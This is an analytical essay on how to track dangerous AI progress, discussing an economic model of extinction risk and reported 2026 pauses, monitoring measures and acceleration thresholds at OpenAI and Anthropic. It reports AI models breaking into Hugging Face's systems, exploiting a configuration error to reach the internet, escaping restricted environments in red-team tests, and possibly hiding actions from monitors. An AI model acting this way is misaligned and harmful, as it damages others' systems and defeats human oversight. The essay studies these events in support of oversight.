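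The conclusion about spending holds up better. With θ = 1 and the lower starting point, removing the 10 percent risk is still worth about 75 percent of consumption. But this figure assumes the risk is removed with certainty, which nobody can offer. To work out how much to spend in practice, we would need to know how much risk the next billion dollars would remove, which the model doesn't estimate. The result supports spending more if good projects exist.

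Growiec and Prettner also compare building transformative AI now with never building it, but they don't consider building it later. Adding a delay to their θ = 1 case gives a rough estimate of when waiting is worthwhile. If building it now carries a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, a one-year delay would have to cut that risk by more than about 1.1 percentage points. With θ = 2, a much smaller cut would be enough, because people already near the ceiling lose very little by waiting.

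Growiec and Prettner's model can't be used to decide which category to track, because it gives the categories the same date. They think a growth explosion requires an AI takeover, since slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back, and they treat the takeover as irreversible. Growth therefore takes off when people lose control. Someone who expects rapid growth with people still in charge would reject the assumption that it requires a takeover, and would also see more to gain from making AI safe than from giving up AI.

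### OpenAI's danger threshold

AI companies made several of these decisions in 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each requires. It therefore comes closest to tracking AI that could cause a catastrophe, although a model can reach the top level without being able to cause an existential one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

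On 7 August, OpenAI decided it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level, and it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September. Acting before confirmation was sensible, because more testing in an insecure environment could have caused the harm the tests were meant to measure.

OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It expanded its monitoring of what models do with tools.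 The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a serious breach seems likely, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

Someone tracking transformative AI would have seen little reason to pause training. Astra's progress in coding would have been a reason to prepare for faster automation of software work, but an economist could do that while training continued. Someone tracking the point of no return would have supported the monitoring but wanted it to start earlier, before any model could break into another company. They would also have asked who outside OpenAI could have ordered the pause if OpenAI had not wanted one.

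The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. OpenAI has good reasons to revise a document from 2023, since it now knows more about how its models fail. But it could also relax the thresholds as its models reach them, so outsiders should compare the new requirements with the old ones.

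### Anthropic's measures of acceleration

Anthropic has started to measure how much of its research AI does. Its R&D Automation Index counts Claude as "leading" a task if it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while people supervise. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. About 90 percent of the work involved close collaboration with Claude.

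The index tracks one route to transformative AI, Karnofsky's automated scientist, and should move long before economic output does. Anthropic decided to publish it and asked other developers to do the same, so that the public could follow how close they are to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds its own successors. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August. The index measures how much work those agents lead, but someone tracking catastrophe would also want to know how often they misbehave and how many incidents the monitors miss.

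Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, sets a threshold for acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the earlier rate. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

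On 10 November, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met this threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met it. These statements are compatible because the 10 November statement was about where the company's research is heading, not about a single model.

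According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurements alone could not have settled whether the true figure was above or below the threshold of 2. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

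Employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Some may have exaggerated, but the gap between 12 and 1.9 also fits the "weak links" argument, because researchers who write code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

An earlier disagreement shows that a precise threshold can be a poor guide to risk. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR calculated from the unredacted version that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. AI can speed up research a great deal before any particular model is dangerous, so measures of acceleration can't replace tests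 of dangerous abilities.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Zinner reports that the company's plans include recording all critical development activity, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, improving security, and testing alignment systematically. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critic complains that the latest version of the policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if Anthropic could not show that the risk was acceptable.

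Someone tracking the point of no return would have asked for more. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that it might lose sight of parts of its own research, and that people might find the process hard to understand and control. By that standard, the useful threshold is the last date when staff can still follow what the AI systems are doing. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company may change its policy to preserve human control over development, and that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design future models safely without meaningful oversight.

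Outsiders also need enough information to intervene. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster. That is a real drawback of publishing the details, but a government could avoid most of it by reading the full evidence in private, and would then be better able to act.

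### Waiting periods and pauses

METR's findings strengthened the argument that people are running out of time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but grants that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. METR found that people still control Anthropic's research and mostly use AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

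Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates its three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would manage the pace of AI together, and the United States would work with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

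Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants the benefits of AI, doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes developers can make it safe. In November he proposed a law based on five principles, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also announced a voluntary version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

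A 60-to-90-day wait would slow development much more than a 14-day wait. METR learned of three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October, so this estimate assumes that a company completes one every six weeks and can't start work on the next until the wait ends. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle from 42 days to 56, while a 60-to-90-day wait would lengthen it to between 102 and 132 days. The real effects would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model. Two weeks gives evaluators some time to test a model before it helps build another, but it won't slow progress much.

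Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. In the θ = 1 version of Growiec and Prettner's model, a six-week delay for the whole world would be worthwhile even if it cut a 10 percent risk of extinction by only about 0.12 percentage points. When only one company delays, its competitors continue, so the world loses less than it would from a general delay, but the risk also falls by less.

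OpenAI's second pause followed an incident in September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, tightened its security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

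These tests gave OpenAI a better reason to restart than a fixed waiting period would have, but OpenAI was still judging its own work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

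A planner focused on transformation would have cared little about these pauses, because a few weeks hardly change a forecast that spans several years. They might have opposed a much longer pause because it would delay medical advances, or supported one because it would give workers time to adjust. A planner focused on catastrophe would have made each restart depend on outside tests of the safeguards, whether that took 11 days or six months.

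For someone tracking the point of no return, whether Anthropic should pause alone for a long time depends on whose influence matters. Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to move the industry towards safer practices, so a pause could reduce Anthropic's influence. But it might reduce humanity's influence very little, and could give governments more time to act. Anthropic also earns more money when it leads, so it has a reason to overestimate how much the world needs it to stay ahead. A law requiring every American developer to pause would remove much of this conflict between the company's interests and humanity's, although developers abroad could still catch up during the pause.
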